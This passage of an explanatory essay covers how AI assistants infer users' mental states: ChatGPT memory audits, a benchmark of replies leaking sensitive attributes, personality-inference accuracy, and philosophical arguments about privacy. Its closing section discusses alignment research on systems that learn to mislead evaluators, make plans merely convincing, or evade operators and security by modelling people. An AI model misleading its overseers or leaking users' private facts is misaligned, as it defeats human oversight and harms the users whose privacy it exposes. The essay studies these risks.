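The researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found them in 4% of cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without an explicit request. The researchers classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, using GPT-4o and checking a sample by hand. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure over career decisions, and another that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

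Most of the psychological entries were less intimate than that. Desires, from life goals to ordinary likes, appeared in 73% of them, and a system that learns preferences is supposed to record desires. Emotions appeared in 14% and beliefs in 11%, or about 150 and 120 of the 2,050 total entries. Still, 35% of participants had health information in their memories, despite OpenAI's policy against storing it unless the user asks.

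Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. They measured grounding by word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. When they compared memories only with the message that triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%. Word overlap is also a weak measure of whether meanings match, since "User hates jazz" shares most of its words with "User loves jazz".

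In their other test, which comes closer to measuring accuracy, they had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. One weakly supported memory, "User likes Nirvana", came from a request for similar bands, which the user might have made for a friend. Even an accurate paraphrase can mislead, because people exaggerate, change their minds and say things in a bad mood.

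In a second audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied the same 1,057 donors as Zaman and Garimella and also found that ChatGPT had saved most of its memories about them, over 95%, without an explicit request. They also report that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. The woman with the sick-leave email mentioned having a fever again. If ChatGPT stored that as "has a chronic illness", the label would carry over into conversations about holidays or job applications, and it might be wrong.

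ChatGPT's memory has changed since both teams collected their data. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, launched in 2024, wrote notes during a conversation. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats, and in 2026 OpenAI introduced a more capable version built around that process. The two audits covered only notes saved during conversations, so their percentages may not apply to the current product. The new system updates memories as time passes, which could make its record of moods more accurate if it removes an entry about loneliness once the user no longer feels lonely. OpenAI evaluates whether the system recalls useful facts, follows preferences and stays current, but a memory could meet all three criteria and still be inaccurate about how a user feels.

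### What a reply gives away

An assistant's conclusions can also reach other people through the messages it writes. The woman's manager sees the email but not her chat. If the assistant remembers her earlier fevers and writes "I'm sorry to be ill again", he learns of a pattern she may have hoped he had missed.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an assistant's replies reveal a sensitive fact about its user. Each invented user had a memory containing 27 ordinary statements and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. An assistant with this memory answered a routine message on the user's behalf, for instance about a hotel booking or a company dinner. Another model, which saw the reply but not the memory, then guessed private facts about the user. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant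 could complete without the sensitive records, and subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the attribute when those records were absent.

The table shows how often a reply named the attribute outright and how often the guesser's first guess was right. The careful prompt told the assistant not to overshare sensitive information.

| Assistant | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, careful prompt | Guessed, careful prompt |
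| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the careful prompt, three of the assistants almost never named the attribute, but the guesser could still often work it out. Most of the clues were requests the assistants made without being asked to, such as for a small fridge for medication, a low-salt meal or a flight that lands before sundown on Friday. Giving GPT-6.1-Sol more time to reason did not reliably help. Neither did deleting the name of the condition from its memory, because a list of insulin supplies is enough to suggest diabetes.

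These rates count a case as a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away, so a single reply would leak less often. The guesser also had instructions to look for private facts, unlike a busy hotel clerk. But a colleague may know the user well enough to notice clues the guesser missed. The attributes concern health, religion and money, so the results do not show how often replies reveal feelings such as the woman's fear of her manager.

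### What a correlation of 0.29 means

Personality is a useful test of accuracy because researchers can compare a model's estimates with people's answers to a standard questionnaire. Most use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated these traits from people's old Facebook posts. The average correlation between the models' estimates and people's own answers was 0.29.

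Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure explains in the other. The square of 0.29 is about 0.08, so the models' estimates explained about 8% of the differences in how people described themselves, leaving 92% unexplained. Another way to read the figure is to ask how often a model would correctly place someone above or below average on a trait. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance is

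1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For 0.29 this comes to 59%, against 50% for tossing a coin. An advertiser choosing between two slogans for a million people could profit from that advantage. It is a poor basis for telling one person that she is neurotic.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and a system can do better when it is free to ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot guided people through a conversation and then scored their traits. Its scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a 50-item questionnaire. Correlations of that size explain 14 to 34% of the variation and place people on the same side of average as the questionnaire did about 62 to 70% of the time. Participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, at about four out of five. But the two gave significantly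 different scores for agreeableness and extraversion, so a person's own sense that a profile fits is weak evidence that it is accurate.

Natural speech seems harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models had limited ability to infer the traits people reported, and called for caution in clinical use. Some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire, which had only ten questions, two for each trait. No model can match such noisy scores perfectly, and when a model's estimate differs from a person's self-description, the estimate will occasionally be more accurate.

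### One detector, a thousand people

Accuracy also depends on how common a condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant screens its users' chats for depression. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who are depressed. Its specificity is also 80%, so it correctly leaves alone 80% of those who are not. If 10% of users are depressed, then among 1,000 users:

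- 100 are depressed, and the detector flags 80 of them and misses 20.
- 900 are not depressed, and the detector flags 180 of them by mistake.

The detector flags 260 people, of whom 80 are depressed, so about 31% of its flags are correct. It is right about 80% of users overall, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 90%, because only about 10% of users are depressed.

The detector's flag still raises the chance that she is depressed from 10% to 31%. That may be enough to justify showing her a helpline number, which does little harm if the guess is wrong, but it would not justify telling her insurer. If a second detector of the same quality also flagged her, the chance would rise to 64%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two models given the same chat and relying on the same stereotypes will usually make many of the same mistakes, so a second flag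 would leave the chance below 64%.

Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. To compare three levels of distress, Wang and colleagues drew a third of their simulated people from each level. If a third of the people tested had the condition, two-thirds of the positive results from the detector above would be correct. If a company tested the detector on such a sample and then released it to the public, that share would fall by more than half.

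More accurate detectors make fewer mistakes, but when a condition is rare, many of their positive results can still be wrong. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a systematic review, describes a study that used two weeks of phone data to identify people with significant depressive symptoms, with a reported sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 93%. If 10% of people were affected, 39% of such a detector's positive results would be wrong. The study also reported an overall accuracy of 91%, which is puzzling because accuracy on any one set of people must fall between sensitivity and specificity.

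### Exposed or misjudged

Of the 260 people the first detector flagged, the 80 who are depressed may be harmed because someone now knows it without their having said so, and the other 180 because someone wrongly believes they are depressed. Horiuchi gives the example of an employer who receives a score labeling a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score can lead the employer to reject her whether or not it is true, so Horiuchi proposes separate duties for weak evidence and for intrusive or coercive use, either of which can apply to a true or a false score.

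Making a detector more accurate affects the people it misjudges and the people it correctly exposes differently. Raising the specificity from 80% to 95% would cut the number of people misjudged from 180 to 45, but would still expose the same 80 people. Raising the sensitivity to 95% instead would expose 95 people and still misjudge 180. A company that responds to complaints about such a detector by promising to make it more accurate is therefore addressing only the complaints of people it misjudges.

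Different people can also face different harms. Zaman and Garimella found that the model exposed users who matched its stereotypes and misidentified those who did not. In their study, a young man in India who talked about programming would have been easy to classify, while a woman with the same job was likely to be misclassified as male. If inferences about mental states follow the same pattern, people who express distress in the expected way will have less privacy, and people who express it differently will be misunderstood more often.

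A false inference does harm only when a person or program acts on it. If ChatGPT wrongly records that a user likes Nirvana, the user gets a few bad playlists. If it wrongly records that the woman with the fever is an anxious person, it may soften her emails for months without her knowing why, and an employer who saw the entry might pass her over for promotion. She could dispute the entry, but she might have to reveal more about her state of mind than it did in order to be convincing. If the entry is true, she has nothing to dispute, and although she can delete it, anyone who has already read it will still know what it said.

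The 20 depressed people whom the detector failed to flag keep their privacy, which protects them if the results go to an employer. But if the results go to a doctor who could have offered treatment, they miss out on that help.

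## Does inferring someone's private thoughts wrong them if the system means well?

In 2014, Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. When a Twitter user signed up, Radar monitored the public tweets of everyone that user followed and sent the user an alert if someone seemed to be in distress. It did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans said that the tweets were public, so "user privacy is not an issue". Within a couple of days, petitioners accused Radar of breaching people's privacy by sharing sensitive information about their mental health. Samaritans suspended the app nine days after the launch and never brought it back.

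Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use the Radar case to ask whether people keep any right to privacy over what can be inferred from things they have made public. Radar complicates the question because it also passed its conclusions on to followers, who could include bullies as well as friends. Suppose instead that the assistant drafting the sick-leave email correctly infers that the woman is afraid of her manager, tells nobody, and uses the inference, if at all, only to help her. Whether or not software can have intentions, the assistant "means well" in the sense that its makers built it to serve her interests and it does so. Philosophers disagree about whether she would have grounds for complaint.

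### The Inference Principle

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that she would have no privacy complaint if the assistant obtained her messages legitimately. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom that he is on dialysis at home and sends him photographs. Tom is a doctor and knows that people need dialysis only when their kidneys are failing. Smith doesn't know this and may not want Tom to know about his kidneys. Mainz finds it plausible that Tom does not violate Smith's right to privacy by inferring that his kidneys are failing.

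Mainz thinks a computer can also infer private information about someone without violating their privacy. In one example, Jones likes to tell his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He then uses the model to calculate how likely Jones is to vote Republican. Jones keeps his politics private and did not know that his truck could reveal them, but on Mainz's view Tim has not violated his privacy.

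Mainz borrows one argument from Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of wealth is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Similarly, if Tom learned each fact properly and reasoned correctly, it is hard to see how he wronged anyone. But the argument works only if drawing the inference does not itself wrong anyone, which Mainz's opponents deny. Nissenbaum's objection to Target's inferences about pregnancy is an example.

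Mainz's better argument is that thoughts alone don't violate rights. A person may have racist thoughts without violating anyone's rights, though acting on them may. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 article shaped much of this debate, held that knowing something about a man cannot in itself violate his right to privacy, though looking at or listening to him can. If she is right, any violation must lie in how someone came to know, and Tom came to know innocently. Mainz adds that readers who believe thoughts can violate rights should still excuse Tim, because the computer drew the inference and he only read the result.

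The principle covers only privacy rights, so a company could still act wrongly by using an inference to manipulate voters. It also does not apply to someone who obtained the original facts by deception. Mainz considers a version of the dialysis case in which Tom asks his questions knowing what he can infer, and knowing that Smith does not know this and would object. Mainz suggests that Tom has then deceived Smith, so the principle doesn't apply.

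Many users of AI assistants may be in Smith's position. The company knows much better than they do what a model can infer from their chats, and some would object if they knew. Mainz would probably reply that people should be more careful, since he notes elsewhere that many now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. But people can know this in general without knowing that an apology for having a fever may reveal a fear of their manager.

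### What she did not mean to reveal

Rumbold and Wilson hold that people can give up a right only intentionally. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car has not given the car away. Someone who lends a neighbour a key so he can water the flowers has not invited him to use the swimming pool, even though the same key lets him in. Likewise, they argue, people who publish one fact keep their right over other facts they did not know it would reveal.

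Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress with a rare genetic disorder that she wants to keep private. To support medical research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, unaware that specialists can detect the disorder in it. A researcher called Brian detects it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he violates her right to privacy, even though she published everything he used.

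Brian also publicised what he found, so his case doesn't test inference alone. To test that, they imagine that Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party, deduces her condition from the stories she tells, and tells no one. They admit that it may seem surprising to say Holmes has done anything wrong, but they accept that he infringes her right if he knows she wants to keep the condition private and makes an effort to work it out. The assistant that infers the woman's fear and never acts on it would be in a similar position if it had reason to think she wanted to keep her fear to herself.

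Rumbold and Wilson soften this view. Nobody can have a duty to avoid a conclusion they can't help reaching. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and then serves a poor coq au vin, his guests can't help noticing. The duty also applies only where there is reason to think that someone wants to keep a fact private. Rumbold and Wilson would therefore allow a program that detects flu from tweets, since flu carries no stigma and the users are already tweeting about their symptoms. But they think a program that detects suicidal thoughts would violate privacy.

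They also exclude judgments of character. In their view, other people decide whether someone is wise or modest, so it is not a private fact that she can disclose or withhold. This exception is awkward when applied to software that infers personality, because the right would cover a score for depression but might not cover one for conscientiousness, even though an employer could use either to reject an applicant.

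Mainz replies that the view is too demanding. If Tim already knew what pickup trucks reveal, and knew he could not stop himself from drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away when Jones drove home and cover his ears when Jones talked about the truck. If Tim could not yet reason well enough to draw it, he might even have a duty not to take a logic course. This objection is strong against a duty on neighbours but weaker against a duty on software companies, which can often decide what to train a model to infer without giving up ordinary social life.

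### Probably depressed

Munch (2021) argues in *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the ethics of privacy, that inferences about mental states can threaten privacy even though most yield only a probability. A typical statistical inference might run as follows: most people who write in a certain way are depressed, this person writes that way, so she is probably depressed. This may not justify believing outright that she is depressed, but it does justify being fairly confident. Munch calls protection against other people's degrees of confidence "credal privacy".

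Munch starts with a clear violation, such as using an X-ray device to see inside someone's safe, and asks what makes it wrong. One answer he defends is that it risks uncovering information that somebody could abuse. Statistical inference carries the same risk, since an employer who wants to avoid hiring depressed people does not need to be certain that an applicant is depressed before rejecting them. Even a flag from the unreliable detector in the previous section might lose someone a job. Munch does not say how high the probability must be before it matters.

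Mainz answers that the snooper with the X-ray device obtains his information illegitimately, but Tim does not. Computer scientists who work on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about individual records, also generally hold that applying a statistical pattern to someone is not a violation. Munch would reply that where the employer got the information makes no difference to the applicant's risk. The dispute is partly about whether privacy protects people only from certain ways of finding things out or also from what others can do once they know.

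The risk of abuse can explain why an inference might be wrong even if nobody ever acts on it. Drunk driving is wrong even when everyone gets home safely, because it puts people at risk. Recording that someone is probably suicidal could be wrong for the same reason if other people might get hold of the record. But this argument gives no reason to object to an inference that nobody could abuse. The philosopher Andrei Marmor also doubts that the argument is about privacy. In his view, the fear that an employer will misuse news of someone's cancer is separate from a concern about privacy.

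Elsewhere in the dissertation, Munch argues that privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgment about others, though he grants that this assumes, controversially, that people have some direct control over their beliefs. Schneider (2024) goes further in *Analogous Wrongs*, treating privacy violations as states of mind, such as knowledge, that are wrongful because they rest on illicit reasons, much as discrimination does. If either is right, Mainz cannot assume without argument that thoughts never violate rights.

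### A twin's secret

What one person shares can reveal something about another. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz describe Peter, who posts online that a genetic test found he is predisposed to heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, had taken a similar test years earlier and told nobody, because the result would reveal Peter's predisposition too. Carl accuses Peter of violating his privacy, and Peter answers that he has a right to share facts about himself.

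Munch and Mainz regard the twins as a special case, because everybody knows that identical twins have the same genes. They argue that people generally have no duty to keep quiet about themselves to prevent inferences about others, because a duty should depend on facts that the person who has it can find out. They imagine Miles, who tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly but carefully avoids mentioning his brother's health. The friend has read a lot of medical research and works out what is wrong. Miles could not have known what the friend would infer, so it would be unfair to blame him. By the same reasoning, the woman with the fever does not wrong her manager by mentioning things from which a model could infer that he mistreats his staff.

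The argument also applies to what people reveal about themselves. Suppose a woman sends a beach photo to an acquaintance, who can tell from her skin that she has early skin cancer and from her missing ring that she has quarrelled with her husband. If sending the photo gave up her right over everything anyone could infer from it, she would bear the consequences of conclusions she could not foresee. Munch and Mainz conclude that she gives up her right only over the photo's contents.

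This seems to conflict with Mainz's earlier paper, which says that people who waive their right over some information also waive it over whatever others infer from it. He could still defend the Inference Principle, but he would have to argue that people have no right against inferences to waive. The joint paper leaves open whether such a right exists, but it does accept that companies releasing anonymised databases have a duty to prevent others from identifying the people in them, because professionals can learn about such risks. AI developers, too, can often learn what their models infer, so they may have duties that neither Miles nor the woman at the beach has.

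### Is acquiring information an action?

Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, deny that people have a moral right to privacy, which the discussion so far has assumed. They define such a right as one that outsiders not acquire true beliefs about matters a person reserves for herself and a chosen few. They argue that rights can forbid only actions, because only actions are under voluntary control, and that acquiring information is something that happens to a person rather than an action. For example, someone with open, working eyes cannot help seeing what is in front of them.

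On one view, people have no duty not to acquire information because they cannot control whether they do, just as they cannot control some emotional reactions. People in danger can often stop themselves from running away, so others may have a right that they stay and help, but they cannot stop their hearts from pounding and have no duty to. People do control how they get information and what they do with it afterwards. Breaking into a house to read a diary violates property rights, and blackmailing the diary's owner is a wrongful use of the information.

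Persson and Savulescu give the example of a person lying naked and helpless in the street. A passer-by who catches sight of her has done nothing wrong, but one who stops to stare probably has. The philosopher Björn Lundgren objects that the person who stares learns more, so acquiring information can violate a right. Persson and Savulescu answer that the wrong lies in the act of continuing to stare, and that a long look might be permissible if the passer-by was trying to find out whether she needed help.

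On this view, a system that meant well could be blameless however much it knew. But a company acts when it trains a model to detect depression or instructs it to list what its users are afraid of, and in Persson and Savulescu's terms these actions are means of acquiring information. They may be acceptable, but that doesn't follow from the claim that acquiring information is not an action. Persson and Savulescu say they offer no substantive guide to which means are acceptable.

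An unrequested inference that a model forms while drafting an email is more like the passer-by's glance. *Privacy and Control* (Davison, 1997) distinguishes compromising someone's privacy from violating it. If a letter from an employee's confidential personnel file lands on a colleague's desk by accident, the employee's privacy is compromised but nobody has violated it, just as a tree that falls on a man has not violated his right not to be harmed. Davison proposes that people owe it to each other not to deliberately form justified beliefs about private matters without consent, unless something more important is at stake.

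Persson and Savulescu could accept much of this by treating the deliberate effort as a wrongful means. A disagreement would remain over someone who can read minds at a glance. They say he violates no right over anyone's body or property, and that it would be hard to justify locking him up or removing his powers to prevent him. An assistant may be in much the same position, since the woman typed her messages into it herself. Persson and Savulescu do allow that the distress such discoveries cause might give people some moral reason to avoid making them, even if nobody has a right that they do so.

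### An observer who knows everything

Persson and Savulescu's favourite argument is a thought experiment about God, whom Christians traditionally regard as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. If people had a right to privacy, an all-knowing being would constantly violate it and so could not be perfectly good. Yet few believers have accused God of violating their privacy. Persson and Savulescu think this is because people really object to bad ways of getting information and bad uses of it, and a perfect being would avoid both. They consider the thought experiment close to conclusive evidence that no right to privacy exists.

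Some philosophers of religion have drawn the opposite conclusion. Douglas Lackey argued in the 1980s that divine omniscience conflicts with a human right to privacy. Margaret Falls-Corbitt and Michael McLain, whose 1992 article Davison discusses at length, responded that God would refrain from knowing some things about people. In their view, a good God would respect people's autonomy, which means letting them decide what others learn about them.

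They also argued that people need some privacy from God in order to develop. Intimacy between people depends on choosing what to reveal, so a person who can only confess what God already knows has a different and less intimate relationship with him. If God sees everything, people can never discover that he trusted them. They may also hesitate to consider repugnant ideas, which serious moral thought sometimes requires, and feel that their thoughts are not entirely their own.

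Davison rejects each of these arguments. Parents who already know that a child has misbehaved often ask anyway, to give the child a chance to own up, and the confession still matters. He says that trust requires giving up control but doesn't require ignorance. He could trust his five-year-old nephew alone with some sweets even if he knew the boy would eat them, and could truthfully say afterwards that the boy had let him down. As for owning one's thoughts, Davison expects that people who believe God knows their thoughts would feel more responsible for them.

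These replies show that intimacy and trust are possible with someone who knows a great deal, but they are less convincing about ordinary life under observation. The child in Davison's example has parents who love him, and he probably has many other thoughts that they know nothing about. A person who believed that software was assessing all her thoughts might find it harder, though not impossible, to think freely. Davison grants that awareness of God can make people feel overburdened by responsibility for their thoughts.

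He raises a further difficulty that applies directly to AI. What people regard as private is itself revealing, and they may want to keep that private too, so it is unclear how God could know which facts to avoid without already knowing too much. Rumbold and Wilson's rule, under which analysts leave alone whatever they have reason to think a person wants to keep private, has the same problem. An assistant that followed it closely would need to estimate whether this woman would mind being seen as afraid of her manager, which is another inference about her mind. It could avoid some of this by relying on what people in general consider private, but it would then get unusual people wrong.

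David Elliott and Eldon Soifer later argued that God has both an excuse and a justification for knowing everything, but that neither applies to the state. To excuse something is to accept that it is regrettable but deny that anyone is to blame, while to justify it is to say that it was right in the circumstances. Inability is one excuse, and God has it if, as Davison argues, he necessarily knows everything because he sustains the world at every moment. A government that reads its citizens' messages and a company that trains a model to infer moods don't have this excuse, because they could choose not to.

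### What an AI system lacks

Persson and Savulescu's example depends heavily on God's perfect goodness, which guarantees that he will use what he knows for the best. No AI company can guarantee this, because its staff have commercial interests and even those with the best motives have to decide whose good counts. Munch imagines a head of government who secretly films a fashion model and broadcasts his life on television because she has calculated that the viewers' pleasure outweighs his misery. She means well towards the public, but many people would still say that she wrongs the model. An assistant that monitored everyone's moods to improve a service for millions could wrong the people it monitored in a similar way.

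A benevolent observer may also do harm by making mistakes. Unlike God, an assistant can be wrong, and some of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues audited had little or no support in the user's history. Persson and Savulescu define the right to privacy in terms of true beliefs, so a false inference may not violate it, but an assistant that wrongly treats someone as fragile still treats her badly.

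Davison notes that God does not tell people about each other's private lives, but Huang, Fu and colleagues found that assistants' replies can reveal sensitive facts even when the assistants are instructed not to overshare. People who may not share the good intentions of a system's builders can also gain direct access to what it has recorded. Employees can open the database, courts can order the company to hand it over, and thieves can copy it.

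Of these differences, other people's access probably matters most. A company that is honest today may have new owners next year, and they could inherit a record that a user is afraid of her manager. If Munch is right that the risk of abuse can make an invasion of privacy wrong, the company has to consider future owners and thieves when deciding whether to make and keep the inference. An assistant that deletes its conclusions when the chat ends reduces this risk, but someone else can draw the same conclusions again as long as the messages remain.

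Good intentions can still justify some intrusions. Rumbold and Wilson describe someone who works out over a family meal that his sister has lost her job. They say that telling the rest of the family would infringe her right to privacy, but might be acceptable if it helped them support her. They do not explain why preventing suicides could not justify Radar in the same way. One difference is that a brother knows his sister and can judge whether her relatives will be kind, while Radar sent its alerts to any follower who had signed up. An assistant that offers a helpline number only to the user herself avoids the risk of alerting someone unkind.

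### An assistant with none of these faults

If an assistant were perfectly benevolent and never erred, and nobody else could ever obtain its conclusions, it could infer that the woman was afraid of her manager without any risk of abuse. Whether the inference would still be wrong depends on what privacy is for.

Rumbold and Wilson adopt Marmor's answer that people have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. People show different sides of themselves to a manager, a friend and a doctor. Their control can only be partial, because nobody can dictate what others think of them. The woman chose to present herself to the assistant as someone who needed a short, polite email. If the assistant treats her as frightened, she has failed to present herself as she chose, however kindly it responds.

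It is unclear whether this counts as a loss, because Marmor's account concerns how people appear to other people. If no person sees the inference, she has as much control as before over how she appears to her manager and her friends. Users who confide in an assistant may well mind what it infers about them, while those who treat it as a tool may care little.

Davison doubts that privacy is about control. He imagines accidentally leaving a briefcase at a friend's house. The friend asks over the phone what is in it, and he answers freely. Unknown to him, the friend would have opened it if Davison had refused to say. He had no power to keep the contents secret, yet nobody violated his privacy, because he chose to tell. Davison concludes that a violation involves a lack of consent, not a lack of control. The woman has not consented to having her fears assessed, so on his account even a flawless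 assistant that deliberately assessed them might violate her privacy, if an assistant can count as someone who forms beliefs about her. It is difficult to say what would count as consent.

Relationships may give her another ground for complaint. According to an older view that Munch develops, a fact about someone is other people's business if they have a relationship with her that entitles them to know it. A doctor may ask about her health and a banker about her savings. Munch argues that when people commit to a relationship they also commit to its norms, and that ignoring those norms fails to respect the people who made that commitment. A woman who uses an assistant as a secretary has not agreed to have it act as her therapist, even if it would be a good one.

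If any of these complaints is sound, it also undermines the argument from a perfectly good observer. Persson and Savulescu assume that such a being could know everything about everyone and conclude that people have no right to privacy, whereas Falls-Corbitt and McLain assume that people do have a claim to privacy and conclude that a perfectly good being would leave some things unknown. Each conclusion depends on a prior belief about privacy, so the thought experiment can't settle the disagreement. For the same reason, a company can't justify letting its assistant infer whatever it likes by saying the assistant is benevolent, because a benevolent assistant might infer less.

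Davison ends his discussion of intimacy with a passage from C. S. Lewis, who wrote that God always knows people completely, as he knows earthworms and cabbages, but that they can change how he knows them by accepting that he does. They then stand before him as persons rather than things. To accept being known, they must be aware of it. If the assistant tells the woman that she sounds worried about her manager, she can agree, correct it or tell it to stick to the email. If it silently leaves out her offer to work that night, she may be better off, but she has no say in whether it treats her as someone who is afraid.

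## Is it safer to build AI that does not model people?

Privacy is one reason to limit what a system learns about people. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make powerful AI do what people intend, have a different reason: a system that understands people well could mislead them without anyone noticing. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes this case. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment theory. They wanted more research on building artificial general intelligence (AGI) without human models. AGI means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

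Kumar and Garrabrant count reward models, as well as profiles of users, as human models. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as reading a plan and approving it. Human models capture these procedures, which a bad plan can pass.

### The transit system

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure that it is safe, so they isolate it and test it on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look sensible and are backed by arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether to trust the designs depends partly on what the system knows about people. If it knows a lot about trains and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what convinces planners, it may have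 made the design convincing rather than good.

In an invented example, half of a system's designs are good, and planners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of approved designs are good. Suppose the system then learns what planners look for. It produces the same mix of designs, and planners still approve 90% of the good ones, but they now approve 60% of the bad ones. Only 60% of approved designs are now good. The planners would see their approval rate rise from 50% to 75%, but not the drop in quality, and might conclude that the system had improved.

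Kumar and Garrabrant call the missing safeguard an independent audit. Leaving out human models does not fully restore it, because engineers who reject a strange design will also fix the system that produced it. After many rounds, they may be left with a version whose faults they cannot see. But this selection happens only when engineers step in, while a system with a human model can aim for approval whenever it is running.

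There is some evidence that an AI can learn to mislead people without modeling any particular person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback made people approve of a model's answers more often, though the answers were not necessarily more correct. People also accepted wrong answers substantially more often. When the researchers used a better reward signal, the model misled people far less, which suggests that flaws in the signal caused the problem.

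### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

A soundly designed AI can still have mistakes in its code, and Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the worst of these are possible only if the AI has information about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, an AI built to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, while an AI built to satisfy human values might pursue the outcomes people most dread.

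Kumar and Garrabrant worry about manipulation for a similar reason. A system could more easily hide its activity or get past its security if it could predict its operators' mistakes. They think a system that models people is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a small error could turn one into the other.

If an AI cares about people's welfare, another powerful actor could threaten to harm people unless the AI co-operates. The actor would have no reason to make such a threat to an AI that cares only about puzzles.

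Another reason to avoid modelling people is that the models themselves might be harmed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computation "mind crime". To predict how a grieving person will behave, a very capable system might simulate her in such detail that the simulation suffers, and it might run that simulation thousands of times. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that modelling people makes it more likely that a system's models will matter morally, because people matter morally and a model of them may share whatever makes them matter. They don't claim to know when a model of a person would start to matter.

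Finally, people pursue goals by making plans, so a system that tries to predict them may end up containing a part that plans too, perhaps towards goals nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises this risk only slightly, and they do not present their overall case as decisive.

### A genie with simple ideas about minds

Alignment theorists have also proposed a milder restriction, a "behaviourist genie" that would carry out tasks for its operators but model minds only in fairly crude ways approved by its designers. For example, it might treat commuters as dots that take the quickest route. Its knowledge of materials and machinery could be as deep as the task required, and supporters hope this would be enough for some very important achievements.

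Enforcing the limit would be hard. The designers would have to detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people affect, which include nearly everything in a city. To rule out mind crime, they would want a test for whether a computation might amount to a person. The test would need to have no loopholes and still allow enough ordinary computation for the genie to work. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject before the genie studied it, but if the genie started one new subject a second, they would have 86,400 to check every day.

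The genie's own programmers are an awkward exception because it has to understand their instructions. The proposal might allow it a better model of them than of other people, good enough to grasp some of their intentions but too poor to manipulate them. It is unclear whether any model meets both conditions.

Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers withholding information about humans from a model trained to answer questions. Such a model might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a human would say, which could be easier. If it had too little information about humans to predict them, it might answer honestly instead. Christiano thinks moderate leaks might be tolerable, but he is uneasy about relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system, which he compares to "security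 through obscurity". Other critics doubt that the restriction solves much, because an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it models people probably has a deeper fault that will show up in some other way.

### What a useful system has to know

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later debated the question with Garrabrant, has a more basic objection. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want very few of them. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want, or bit of information, can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits can leave about one in a million. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits. In Shah's view, the most useful systems will be those that gather and correctly interpret the most bits, and such a system will understand people very well, whether or not anyone designed it to.

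It is hard to design the transit system without modeling people, because the designer has to know how much passengers hate changing trains and whether they will feel safe on an empty platform at night. Without these facts, the designer may plan trains that run on time but that nobody uses.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They accept that a task like transit design is hard even to specify without modelling people, and that puzzles contain traces of the people who set them. They also admit that it is unclear how to use a system without human models well. An AI that is very good at proving theorems does not by itself make the future better, and people who try to write down exactly what they want from a machine usually leave out something they care about.

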